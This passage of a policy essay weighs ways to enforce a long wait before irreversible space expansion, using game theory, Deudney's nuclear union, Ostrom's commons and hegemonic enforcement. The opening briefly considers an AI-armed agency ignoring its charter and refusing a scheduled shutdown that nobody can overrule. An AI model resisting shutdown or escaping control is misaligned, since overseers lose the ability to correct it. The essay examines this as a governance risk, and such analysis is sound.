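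Even a well-chosen end date for the agency's powers works only if someone can enforce it. The Roman Republic limited the emergency office of dictator to six months, and for centuries its holders generally stepped down. They depended on citizen soldiers and on other officials who expected normal government to return. After generals gained armies loyal to themselves, Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. An agency with an AI army might be able to ignore its charter without anyone's cooperation.

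Independent states could keep enough weapons to dissolve the agency by force if it refused to disband on its expiry date. That would make the date credible, but the agency would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it could not prevent every threat to its supremacy. The same weapons might also let states break away early and launch their own probes.

Designers could instead try to give the agency the goal of enforcing the wait for 50 years and then shutting down. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI can preserve almost any goal, which would include this one. People would then not have to rely on human rulers to give up power. However, they could not fully test the shutdown before it was due. They could require the agency to surrender some powers earlier to see whether it complied, but discovering a refusal would help only if they could still overrule it.

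## The case that patient powers could restrain one another

If rival powers could restrain one another, nobody would need to create a world agency or work out how to make it stop. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that selfish individuals could not cooperate without a strong government. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) replied that they sometimes can if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because each can respond to cheating by withdrawing cooperation. Game theorists have worked out when that threat is strong enough. Their results suggest that patient powers are better able to restrain one another, but the results apply much better to preparations for an irreversible step than to the step itself.

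### Why repetition helps

Suppose two powers agree not to build launch sites for intergalactic probes, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement. The standard model of such a choice is the prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod uses these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B holds back | B breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks the agreement | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

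He names four payoffs: the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the temptation to cheat a cooperator (T = 5), the punishment when both cheat (P = 1), and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a cheat (S = 0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and R is more than the average of T and S, so that the players can't do better by taking turns to cheat. In a single round, each power gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

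Repetition gives each power something to lose. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point next year. It is lower for a power that is impatient or that may not exist next year. Suppose both powers follow a "grim trigger" strategy, which means holding back until the other cheats and then breaking the agreement every year from then on. A power that always holds back gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A power that cheats gets T once and P in every later year. Holding back is at least as good if

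R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so two powers can keep the agreement without a higher authority if each values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

A power that expects to last for millennia could pass this test easily. One with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse, and no other reason to discount the future, has a δ of 0.999. It would hold back even if cheating once brought 2,000 points instead of 5, because after cheating it would lose 2 points a year for a very long time. With a δ of 0.9, it would cheat if doing so once brought more than 21 points.

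The strategies need not be as harsh as grim trigger. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the simplest of the 14 entries, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament, where the 62 entrants knew the results of the first. No program in either tournament could destroy its opponent or leave the game.

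### The folk theorem

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version for outcomes that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the single game. Players who are patient enough can sustain any such outcome by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently.

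*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extends this result to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. With two players, if either violates the agreement, both do their worst to each other for a set number of rounds and then resume cooperation. Any cheating during the punishment starts it again. Patient players will therefore carry out the punishment, because cheating would delay the return to cooperation.

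The theorem proves only that restraint is possible. Keeping the agreement is an equilibrium for patient powers, but so is breaking it every year, since neither gains by holding back alone. An unfair deal can also be an equilibrium. Suppose A always holds back while B breaks the agreement every second year, so that A averages 1.5 points a year and B averages 4. If A's only alternative is 1 point a year, a patient A will accept this. Rasmusen (1992) sums up the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes, and the powers can't use the theorem to predict which one will occur.

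Patience may even delay agreement. According to Wikisum's *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, a set of anonymous reading notes, the political scientist James Fearon objected in 1998 that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they care about the future. Powers negotiating a deal that will last 10,000 years would therefore have reason to argue for a long time over who gets what.

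The theorem also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the powers agree to wait for exactly 50 years, neither would lose any future restraint from the other by cheating in year 50. Each therefore expects the other to cheat that year, so neither has a reason to hold back in year 49, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This is a problem for the long reflection, which is meant to end. An expiry date would protect people from a permanent world agency, but it could undermine a treaty among rivals.

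The powers could avoid this problem in several ways. The treaty could end when they meet some condition, such as broad agreement on what to do next, so that nobody can predict the end date. It could also promise each power a share of what lies beyond the solar system and withhold that share from any power that cheated, so that cheating would have consequences even in the final year. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt about an opponent's motives can help too. If each player thinks the other might punish cheating even when it gains nothing by doing so, the two may cooperate for most of a long but finite game.

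### A defector who may escape

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) argues that repetition helps only if one round does not substantially change the payoffs in later rounds. This condition matters more here, and Oye calls it "quite restrictive" in practice. Yearly military budgets roughly meet it, because a state that spends too little this year can spend more next year. It fails for a surprise attack that favours the attacker, since the victim may have few options left.

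An irreversible action is an extreme case of a move that changes the later game. Suppose a power that breaks the agreement has a probability q of escaping punishment for good, perhaps because its probes are out of reach or because it has won control of the Earth. It then enjoys E points a year forever. If it fails, it gets P a year forever, as before. Holding back is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[(1 − q)P + qE]

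As δ approaches 1, the one-off gain T stops mattering and the condition becomes

R ≥ (1 − q)P + qE, or q ≤ (R − P)/(E − P)

With R = 3, P = 1 and E = 20, q can be at most 2/19, or about 0.105. The table shows how patient the powers must be for restraint to hold at different chances of escape.

| Chance of escape (q) | Lowest δ at which both hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 |
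| 0.11 | None |

A more patient power gives less weight to a temporary gain, but not to a permanent one. At q = 0.11, more patient powers have less to gain from cheating, though they always gain something. At q = 0.25, the average payoff after cheating is 5.75 points a year, which is more than the temptation itself, so the most patient powers have the most to gain from cheating.

Larger prizes leave less room for error. If E were 200, the highest safe q would be about 1%, and if E were a million, it would be about two in a million. The actual values of q and E depend largely on the physics of pursuit and on how decisive a technological lead is.

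These figures assume that a power that waits gets only 3 points a year forever. If the wait ends in a division of everything within reach, a very patient power will care mainly about its share. Suppose ten powers would divide the resources equally, a successful defector would take them all, and a failed one would get nothing. A successful defector then gets ten times what it would get by waiting, so a power gains by defecting only if q is above 0.1, however many galaxies are at stake. If the powers trust the promise of a share, the safe level of q therefore doesn't fall towards zero as the prize grows. But the promise would do little to deter a small power that expected a small share.

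Some writers doubt that defection is so tempting. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that rival states are in a prisoner's dilemma over AI, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing would greatly increase catastrophic risks, including for the winner, and questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. The risks reduce T and E, and q is lower if a loser can still fight back.

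If each power preferred mutual restraint to cheating while the others held back, the powers would face what game theorists call a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Each power would want to wait as long as it expected the others to wait, so the treaty would mainly serve to reassure each that the others were waiting. Such preferences seem plausible in a dangerous race to build AGI, but less so for a well-tested probe that harms nobody at home.

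Powers could also deliberately change the payoffs. Oye cites states that station troops on an ally's troubled frontier as hostages to their own good behaviour. Similarly, a power could put its launch industry in a rival's territory, which would make a secret launch harder. Oye points out that such gestures often leave the power making them more open to exploitation.

### Punishment without ending the restraint

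In grim trigger, if one party breaks the agreement, the others punish it by breaking the agreement too. That works for tariffs, which governments can lower again afterwards. If the agreement is about launching probes, the punishment would be a launch race, which would end the wait. The powers would need some other penalty, such as cutting off trade or destroying the offender's launch sites. They would also need to apply it while the offender was still preparing to launch, when the violation is reversible and the repeated game is still a fair model.

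Restraint therefore depends on how quickly the others notice cheating. If they need k years, the cheat collects T for k years before the punishment begins, and the condition for restraint becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs and a δ of 0.95, powers hold back if they expect others to detect cheating within 13 years, but not if it takes 14. With a δ of 0.999, the limit rises to 692 years. However, the calculation ignores escape, and a cheat that kept a launch site hidden for that long would presumably have launched something before the others found it.

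### False alarms and second chances

Monitoring also produces errors of the opposite kind. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled firms that secretly agree to limit their output and keep prices high. The firms can't see how much the others produce. They can see the market price, but it may fall because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they compete hard for a fixed period before returning to the agreement.

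The threat of a price war deters every firm from cheating, but weak demand still sets one off from time to time. Every firm can work out that the others haven't cheated. They start the price war anyway, because if low prices went unpunished, cheating would become profitable.

How much the powers lose in such episodes depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in half of the years in which a power cheats and in 5% of the years in which nobody does. With Axelrod's payoffs and very patient powers, each alarm must lead to at least three years of punishment to deter cheating. A false alarm comes after 20 good years on average, so the powers would spend about 13% of their time punishing each other when nobody had cheated. If the inspectors noticed only a fifth of violations, each punishment would have to last ten years, and the powers would spend a third of their time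 on mistaken punishment. Evidence that identified the culprit would help, because the others could then punish that power alone and go on cooperating among themselves, which Green and Porter's firms cannot do.

False alarms are a reason to forgive. With a 1% chance of one each year, cooperation under grim trigger would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. But forgiveness is dangerous if a cheat might escape. Suppose a power that tries to cheat and fails loses 6 points over three years of punishment, then gets a fresh start, while one that succeeds gains 17 extra points a year forever. Even at q = 0.05, where permanent punishment would deter cheating, the expected gain from an attempt exceeds the expected loss within about seven years, and a power that fails can try again. Under this rule, any chance of escape above zero makes cheating worthwhile for a patient enough power.

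The powers could deal with this by making the penalty temporary and the precautions permanent. For example, they might lift sanctions after three years but keep inspectors at the offender's launch sites. A power punished after a false alarm would lose some privacy but regain its trade, and a guilty one would have little chance of a second attempt.

Monitoring must also be good enough for the years when cheating is most tempting. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) describes firms that are often most tempted to break a price agreement when demand is high, because they can gain more at once. A breakthrough in propulsion could similarly increase the temptation to break a treaty. If q is 1% in most years but 20% in the decade after the breakthrough, the average is a poor guide to whether restraint will survive that decade.

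### Who would carry out the punishment?

Punishing a cheat can hurt the punisher, so after the damage is done a power may prefer to carry on as before. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this makes many threats implausible. If two players have promised to stop cooperating forever after any violation, the victim can suggest overlooking it, and both gain by agreeing. A player who expects this has less reason to fear the threat.

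Their remedy in the prisoner's dilemma is a punishment that benefits the victim: the cheat must cooperate for a while as the victim defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, the cheat gets 0 and the victim 5 in each such round, so the victim has no reason to end the punishment early. One round is enough if δ is at least two-thirds, because the cheat gains 2 points by cheating and loses 3 in the following round. A treaty could similarly require an offender to compensate its victims with money or part of its future share of space resources, though the offender would have a reason to pay only if it remained within reach.

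Renegotiation limits cooperation more tightly in some other games. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on price can sustain the full joint profit only if neither gets much less than a third of it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the players can't improve on the single-game outcome at all. All of the games they study have two players.

With more players, each may hope that somebody else will do the punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by rewarding those who take part, so that a power that joins the sanctions is better off afterwards than one that stays out. This requires that some players can be rewarded without rewarding the others. In one of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so rewarding a punisher also rewards the offender, and the folk theorem fails.

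Oye adds that cooperation generally gets harder as more states take part. He suggests that states can build regimes, the shared rules and institutions that Robert Keohane studied, or split a large bargain into bilateral and regional ones, though they would lose some of the benefits. Regional deals would work badly for a ban on probes, because a launch from any region would break the restraint everywhere. They might work better for inspections, since neighbours could inspect each other.

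### Leaders, states and AI

A state may last for centuries, but the people who decide for it usually care about a much shorter period. Oye notes that leaders in their final term probably discount the future more than those who face re-election. A leader who has a 10% chance of losing office each year and cares about nothing afterwards has a δ of at most 0.9. That is enough when q is zero, but at q = 0.1 restraint needs 0.95, so the leader would cheat even if the state as a whole would do better to wait. Governments may also lack the control that reciprocity requires. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has made a concession in return.

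Short horizons can support restraint, however, if the gains from cheating are distant. Someone with a δ of 0.99 values a point 1,000 years from now at about 0.00004 of a point today. With a δ of 0.9999, the same point is worth about 0.90. A president who thinks in decades would see little gain in a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach, although prestige might still be tempting. The powers most willing to wait through a very long reflection may therefore be the most interested in sending probes. Permanent control of the Earth, by contrast, would bring immediate gains and tempt patient and impatient leaders alike.

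An AI-run power that preserved its goals through error correction could be extremely patient, with a discount factor δ very close to 1. It could also remember every past violation, and it might apply a conditional policy more consistently than a government with rival ministries. If AI made inspections faster and more accurate, false alarms would do less damage. Software might also let powers commit in advance to punishing violations.

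None of this guarantees a low q. Faster research could shorten the time between a secret decision and a launch, leaving rivals less time to notice. E might also rise, depending on the AI systems' goals. A system that values each additional galaxy as much as the last would value escape enormously, while one that cares mostly about the welfare of people on Earth would value it very little. For powers that value galaxies in the first way, extreme patience would make restraint depend almost entirely on whether the others could stop an escape.

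## The case for shared authority without a world state

Mutual punishment restrains a power only if the others notice its violation in time and agree to act. Work by Daniel Deudney and Elinor Ostrom suggests that shared institutions could make both more likely without putting anyone in charge of the whole world. Deudney is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies nuclear weapons and space. Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her research on how communities manage common resources.

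### The nuclear one-worlders

In the first 15 years after Hiroshima, many scientists and political thinkers concluded that the atomic bomb had made a world of sovereign states too dangerous to keep. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, calls them nuclear one-worlders and writes that almost all of them thought security required a world state.

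Advocates of a world state disagreed about what kind it should be. The American analyst James Burnham wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb, and then form a world government. A committee in Chicago called for a liberal democratic world federation. More cautious federalists proposed a world state whose only power would be to hold all nuclear weapons. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people identified with humanity as they did with their nations.

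All of them worried that a world government might become a tyranny. They suggested many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on, and Deudney thinks this left them at an impasse.

Daniel Deudney agrees with supporters of a world state that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to have no authority above states. But in *Bounding Power* (2007) he questioned whether that authority had to be a state. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, he explained why the usual routes to a world state are blocked. States have often grown by conquest, but nuclear weapons make rivals easier to destroy and harder to conquer. States have also formed to resist outside enemies, and humanity as a whole has none.

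The lack of enemies also makes a world state less necessary. Countries keep armies largely because of other countries. A global government would have no foreign rivals, so its designers could deny it an army from the beginning.

### A union in which nobody can act alone

Deudney calls his alternative "negarchy", an order in which members restrain one another and nobody rules. His historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, when the states had their own militias and the central government had only a small army.

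In his nuclear union, members would first inventory the world's plutonium and enriched uranium and stop producing plutonium. They would then dismantle every deployed weapon. Each member could keep the means to rebuild some weapons, stored at isolated, heavily defended sites. These sites would be alike in every country and open to monitoring by the other members. The arrangement would "lengthen the fuse", because a government that decided to use nuclear weapons would first have to build them.

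More than one authority would have to approve any use of nuclear weapons. One version in *Bounding Power* would give a global agency part of the launch codes, which it could release only under certain conditions. Members would make matching changes to their own constitutions, and courts could try individual leaders for violations. The central bodies would have almost no force of their own, and members could withdraw.

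A similar union could cover intergalactic probes. No member would keep one ready to launch, and several members would each control a part that every launch needed. The main benefit would again be time. Suppose the other members have a 10% chance each month of discovering an illegal probe project, and stop every one they discover. A project that takes one month has a 90% chance of success, but one that takes 24 months has only about an 8% chance. In the repeated game with a permanent prize of 20 points a year, very patient powers held back only if the chance of escape was below about 10.5%. Under these assumptions, construction would have to take at least 22 months to deter such powers.

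Allowing members to withdraw seems dangerous when a single launch could end the restraint. It is less dangerous if a departing member still has to build its probe, because the others then have warning. But the warning only helps if they are willing to stop the launch by force, and members have little real freedom to leave a union that would attack them for preparing one.

### The problem of hidden weapons

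Deudney's main critic, Campbell Craig of Cardiff University, thinks such a union could not work. His *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* argues that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons could reliably prevent nuclear war. A few hidden bombs would be decisive once everyone else had disarmed, and bombs are easy to hide. Craig quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who in 1946 considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating too weak. To give a stronger guarantee, the union would need intrusive inspectors and enough force to act on what they found, which would make it much more like a state.

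Craig also objects that only the United States could lead the union, and that Russia and China would therefore reject it. But this objection also counts against his own solution, since he accepts that the great powers would refuse a world state dominated by one of them.

How well the point about hidden weapons applies to probes depends on the engineering. If sending a probe to another galaxy requires an enormous launch system, inspectors could find the system more easily than a warhead. If a small probe could leave on an ordinary rocket, the union would face all the difficulties Craig describes.

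### Staying home or forming a federation

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argued that humanity should put off settling space for a long time. A review by Perkovich (2022) quotes his advice to "stay home" for the foreseeable future and leave later generations "a firm base" for deciding what to do. Deudney would wait at least several centuries, which in practice is much like a long reflection.

One of Deudney's reasons for restraint in space, given in the 2016 interview, is that large-scale expansion would probably produce a highly centralised world government. A state that dominated the Earth's orbit with weapons could dominate the planet. Independent colonies could also become the outside enemies that humanity now lacks, and the Earth would have to unite and arm against them. Restraint in space would therefore help keep the union's centre weak. By the same reasoning, one successful breakaway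 colony might drive the remaining members to create the world state they had tried to avoid.

Deudney would also apply joint control to asteroid deflection. In 2022, NASA's DART mission crashed a small spacecraft into a 160-metre asteroid to change its path. The same technique could protect the Earth, move asteroids for mining, or aim them at an enemy. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, Deudney (2023) therefore wants the leading spacefaring states to carry out all deflection tests together.

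Cody_Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, objects that the book does not properly address the coercion needed to keep everyone on Earth. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants Deudney's union to enforce a wait, because he gives its central authority so little coercive power.

In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) favours a stronger central authority. He agrees that unregulated expansion into space would be dangerous, but argues that humanity should build institutions to govern it instead of staying home. He thinks the world will need a federal government anyway to deal with problems such as war and climate change. The United Nations could first take on more oversight of space, perhaps through a world space agency, and a federation could later include the colonies.

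Crawford points out that federations can take in new members, as the United States did when it grew from 13 states to 50. Colonies that belonged from the start would not be foreign threats, and the federation could guarantee their citizens' rights. Distance within the solar system need not prevent this, since a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

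His comparison works less well beyond the solar system, where messages take years. Ships would also travel much more slowly than messages, so a federation might learn of a forbidden launch within hours and still be unable to stop it. Crawford acknowledges that the American union suffered a catastrophic civil war but regards it as a success overall. One attempted secession in more than two centuries is a good record for most purposes, but a restraint on probes might not survive one. The federal government also kept the union together by defeating the states that left. A federation able to do that on a planetary scale would resemble Bostrom's singleton more than Deudney's union.

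### How villages manage a commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that shared a resource any member could overuse, such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. They had made and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries. Many economists had assumed that such communities needed either private property or government control.

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. In 1483, residents founded an association to regulate their summer pasture, forests and wasteland. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not automatically gain rights to the commons. A rule dating from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the fine.

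The winter rule tied each family's share to the hay it could store, which was visible to neighbours and expensive to increase. Villagers also counted the cows at the start of the summer to determine each family's share of the cheese. The official kept half of each fine, which gave him a personal reason to enforce the limit, so the village did not depend on volunteers to punish their neighbours.

Ostrom compared cases like this with others in which the commons collapsed, and identified eight "design principles" typical of the commons that lasted. The table gives an assessment of how well these principles would apply to a few great powers that had agreed not to launch probes.

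| Ostrom's principle | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | At first, but the list of capable actors grows as launches become cheaper |
| Rules that suit local conditions | For inspections; the ban itself must be the same everywhere |
| Users help to make the rules | Yes, and a few powers can do this more easily than many |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Yes, though military secrets are harder to inspect than cows |
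| Penalties start small and increase | Only for preparations, since no penalty can reverse a launch |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes, especially after a false alarm |
| Higher authorities let users organise | Nobody above the powers can forbid their rules, or help to enforce them |
| Large systems have several layers | National regulators can supervise companies, but nobody stands above the powers |

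The principle of increasing penalties needs the most adjustment. In a village, a mild first fine reminds a careless neighbour of the rules without turning him into an enemy. The village can tolerate a few violations because the grass grows back. Powers that had banned probes could impose a small fine for a late report, demand permanent inspections after finding an undeclared factory, and destroy any assembled probe.

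Differences in power are a bigger problem. No family in Törbel could have defeated the rest of the village, and the village belonged to a larger political order. A great power might be able to resist all the others, or threaten them with so much damage that they would rather let it cheat.

### From villages to the climate

Ostrom extended her ideas to global problems in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), a paper for the World Bank, and in a 2010 article. She argued that governments should not wait for one global treaty to solve climate change. Households, cities, companies and countries all contribute to emissions, and many benefit directly from reducing their own. Insulation can lower a family's heating bill, for example, and burning less coal gives a city cleaner air. Small efforts can also build trust and let people compare policies.

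She acknowledged that in polycentric systems, polluters may move to places with looser rules, policies may conflict, some claimed reductions may not be real, and some people may contribute nothing.

Restraint would offer fewer local benefits, since banning intergalactic probes does not give a city cleaner air. Her approach, like regional treaties, therefore seems better suited to supporting tasks, such as licensing companies, sharing research and training inspectors, than to the ban itself. Those tasks still matter because a global ban needs local officials who know what nearby factories produce.

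### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that if countries know exactly where a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is clearly worthwhile, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Each country has good reason to do its part, because falling short would bring disaster on itself too. But even powers that want to avoid a disaster may not know how far they can safely go.

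Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how much they planned to give, but neither was binding.

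In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
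| Both | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

In 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, contributions were so low that catastrophe was certain. In the other four it was at least 80% likely, and it happened in all of them. The 20 groups proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but about four in five of their members gave less than they had promised. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least what they had promised.

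The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is uncertain, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the chip's ordinary return. A player who contributes a €1 chip therefore gets back less than it cost, even though the group as a whole gains €2. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has exactly enough chips, a player who withholds one saves €1 but loses €15.

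Uncertainty does less harm when it is small. With these payoffs, if the range of possible thresholds were narrower than about 16 chips, players would again have a selfish reason to buy the last chips. In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around such a dividing line. Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none, because it still produces more cooperation, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

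Powers practicing restraint may find it hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Sending a probe to another galaxy plainly is, but it's harder to judge building a factory on the Moon that can copy most of its own parts, or handing a government's decisions to AI systems one ministry at a time. Each step may seem safe enough to the power taking it, and no one may be sure that a step was irreversible until it's too late to go back.

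The powers could agree on a clear line well short of any plausible danger. For example, they could ban every machine beyond the Moon's orbit that can make more than half of its own parts. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing exactly where the real danger begins. But crossing the agreed line would not cause a catastrophe by itself, so the powers would have to penalize violations themselves. For climate treaties, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out, which can make joining worthwhile as long as others join.

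A known line would also be less effective if crossing it benefited whoever crossed it. In the experiment, catastrophe cost everyone money, including those who caused it, but a power that launched first might gain whole galaxies. The results apply better to dangers that everyone shares, such as an AI system that nobody can control. The students also played only once, with equal resources and no way to punish each other.

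Even so, the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold show the risk of depending on everyone. In each group, one person gave much less than promised. Those two people were 1% of the 200 players who knew the threshold, but they caused 10% of these players' groups to fail.

### What several authorities can do better

Defenders of shared authority can point out that several inspectorates are less likely than one to miss a violation. Suppose five inspectorates each have a 70% chance of noticing an illegal launch site and a 2% yearly chance of a false alarm. If the powers act whenever any one of them raises an alarm, they miss only about 0.2% of violations, but they act on a false alarm in almost 10% of years. If they wait until two agree, they still catch about 97% of violations and act mistakenly in only about 0.4% of years. These figures assume that the inspectorates work independently,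 and five that relied on the same satellite images would do little better than one.

Local knowledge can make each inspectorate more effective. An engineer at a rocket factory may recognise an unusual order that a distant agency would overlook, just as farmers in Törbel could tell how much hay a neighbour had. Deudney's proposals for open laboratories and joint weapons tests would give foreign scientists some of this knowledge. A secretive government could still punish people who spoke to inspectors, so the powers would need to protect informants.

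A shared system also has no single office whose capture would give someone control of the world. If one power became a dictatorship, the others could shelter its refugees, refuse its demands and keep their own institutions. This protects much better against a world tyrant than against an escape, because a faction that just wanted to launch a probe might need to capture only one country with a launch site. Deudney's rule that nobody may use the most dangerous means alone would help if other members physically controlled something the launch required. If they could only refuse permission, a faction that had seized the site could ignore them.

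## The case for enforcement by one dominant power or coalition

Even if several inspectorates find an illegal launch site, someone still has to shut it down, and each power may hope that another will take the risk. A dominant power could shut it down alone, without governing the other states. Supporters can cite a theory of why a dominant power would enforce restraint, and a case in which one country spent 60 years forcing a moral restraint on others.

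### Why one power might pay for everyone

In 1973 the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer". Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, trace the idea to two periods of unusually open trade, one under Britain in the late nineteenth century and one under the United States in the mid-twentieth. The general version, hegemonic stability theory, treats order as a public good, which benefits countries whether or not they help provide it.

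Suppose enforcing a ban on probes costs 30 units a year and is worth 100 to the world. If ten equal powers each get 10 of the benefit, none will pay 30 alone. A power that gets 40 would gain even if it paid the whole bill.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon pays for order and everyone gains, from a coercive one, in which it makes the others contribute. A hegemon with that power may also be able to demand tribute for itself. Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that dominant powers build international institutions to serve their own interests.

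In *America the Predatory Hegemon* (2026), a Foreign Affairs conversation, Stephen Walt of Harvard says the Trump administration practices "predatory hegemony", using American power to extract "concessions, tribute, and displays of deference" from allies and adversaries alike. Preble's *Some Thoughts about Power* quotes Walt's view that this may work for a time but will fail in the long run because it is ill suited to a world with several competitors. A hegemon with a large lead in AI might have no competitors, so Walt's reason for expecting failure might not apply.

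### When the hegemon declines

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) corrected the theory by arguing that cooperation can outlast the power that made it possible. On his account, the institutions are the public good that a hegemon supplies. They clarify expectations and help states notice violations and settle disputes, so states may keep them after the hegemon declines. An inspectorate for launch sites could survive this way, but if the hegemon had also supplied the only weapons able to intercept a probe, other states would need to replace them.

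Snidal corrected the theory by pointing out that a small group can supply the same good. In the example above, suppose the largest power's benefit falls from 40 to 20 and two others also get 20 each. None would pay 30 alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 10 for a net gain of 10. The theory rules this out only by assuming that states cannot act collectively. Snidal's models show that a hegemon's decline may even leave the world better off, with the benefits more fairly shared. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* calls such a set of great powers a "group hegemon" if an institution shapes their behaviour.

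The evidence for the original theory is weak. Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", with mixed results for trade and contested results for war. In their model, a very strong leading state forms a small coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a weaker leader forms a broad coalition whose members each contribute less. Neither is ideal for restraint, which needs every capable actor to comply fully. A small coalition would have to coerce the states outside it.

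### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52% of the people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Other countries did not follow as Parliament had hoped, and Britain spent the next 60 years trying to make them.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives and an average of 1.78% of national income a year in its campaign against the slave trade. They consider it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Ships, diplomats and courts accounted for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, including 0.55% from the slave trade and 0.54% from reduced exports to its West Indian colonies.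 Britain lost far more income by giving up this business than by policing others, and the same could be true of a hegemon that gave up settling space.

International law made it difficult for Britain to suppress the slave trade. In peacetime the Royal Navy could not search a foreign ship without its government's permission, so slave traders sailed under whichever flag still protected them from search. Britain therefore sought treaties that allowed each side to search the other's ships, set up courts with judges from both countries, and let those courts condemn a ship equipped for slaving even if it had no captives aboard. It also paid some governments to cooperate. From the 1830s it relied more on force, with very different results.

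| Country | What Britain did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Began searching its ships without consent in 1839 | Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty in 1842 |
| Brazil | Authorised searches in 1845 and raided its harbours in 1850 | Brazil began to enforce its own ban |
| France | Searched its ships under an 1831 agreement | French anger led to the agreement's suspension in 1845; France freed its slaves in 1848 for its own reasons |
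| United States | Claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying the US flag | Britain backed down; the US agreed to searches in 1862 |
| Spain | Began searches in Cuban waters in 1858 | Britain withdrew after US protests; Cuba banned slave imports in 1867 |

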